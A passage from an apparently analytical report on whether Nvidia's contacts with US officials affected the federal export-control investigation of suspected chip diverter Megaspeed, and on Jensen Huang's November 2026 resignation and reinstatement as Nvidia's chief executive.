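Both orders could have innocent explanations. A department may want one senior official to coordinate contact with an important company, and keeping a suspect's name quiet can protect an investigation. But Nvidia held many of the records the agents needed, and the political appointee Nvidia's lawyer had called now controlled their access to the company. If the second order stopped agents from mentioning Megaspeed to banks, freight companies or server makers, it would have made the chips hard to trace.

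Nvidia says Teter was providing information, learning what the rules required and helping to stop illegal shipments. A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents to handle the case "by the book" and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. As YAC News notes, the order of events does not prove that the call caused the restriction, or that the restriction changed any decision in the case.

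The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) issued a joint statement on 16 November to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. The statement does not mention the two orders or Nvidia's contact with Kessler. Transferring a criminal case to prosecutors is normal. To judge this transfer, congressional investigators would need the written instructions, the name of whoever gave them and a list of any steps the agents had planned but could not take.

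Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent separately complained of delay, saying that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had for months favoured putting Megaspeed on an export control list, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide on additions to the Entity List by majority vote. If Bessent is right, the three departments may have had enough votes to act without Commerce. Perhaps they did not because nobody forced a vote, or because prosecutors wanted to avoid alerting the company. Bessent also had a reason to blame a colleague.

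The delay ended quickly once the inquiry became public. BIS issued its November rule, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the first policy response to the scandal. On 24 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, so Nvidia and other American companies now need a licence to sell to it (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 2026). The speed suggests that the department could have acted earlier, but does not explain why it waited.

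The Democratic leaders of the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees have opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) notes that Lutnick's family finances face separate scrutiny, though this is not evidence that they affected the Megaspeed case. Mollman and Feldman report that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

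Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia, but according to a source quoted in AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), they regard the company as a witness, not the focus of their investigations.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. Nvidia made Colette Kress interim chief executive and began looking for a successor. On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, and he has been chief executive since then.

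Nvidia said that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Trump said he had "convinced" the directors. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other technology leaders had also lobbied for Huang and that Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply.

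These accounts show that the administration helped a chief executive return while federal agencies were still examining his company's sales, but not that Huang or Nvidia promised anything in exchange. A president who cares about the stock market has a reason to protect a company as large as Nvidia, even if it spends nothing on lobbying. Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday on 23 November, a gain of roughly $1 trillion, and Nolan credits the news with lifting the S&P 500 by 5%.

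The same dependence could make officials reluctant to punish Nvidia if they found a serious export violation. The board's independent investigation is continuing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has reportedly opened a civil inquiry into the company's disclosures. Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer. According to Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), the chief security officer will report directly to him. Stronger compliance staff should help, but the commercial pressure would remain if the compliance officer could refuse a sale only with Huang's agreement.

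In that statement Huang wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That would not necessarily clear Nvidia, because under US export law a seller can be at fault for ignoring a high probability of diversion. Huang also said he had never shared confidential information with the former Megaspeed executive or received an official warning about her.

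Huang told senators that he had only recently learned why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. But Teter testified that he ordered the block in October 2025 and told Huang "right away", according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), which examined all 183 pages of the transcript. Both men were recalling a conversation more than a year old, so the conflict does not prove that either lied.

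The October date is also in doubt, because the joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice puts Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no sell" list in June. If October is right, Nvidia may have kept supplying the company for about four months after federal agents inspected it. Or Nvidia may have stopped some sales in June and the rest in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that equipment kept arriving after the cut-off. Server makers or distributors may have supplied it without a new order from Nvidia. Dated sales orders and shipping records would show when Nvidia stopped selling and who sold the equipment that arrived afterwards.
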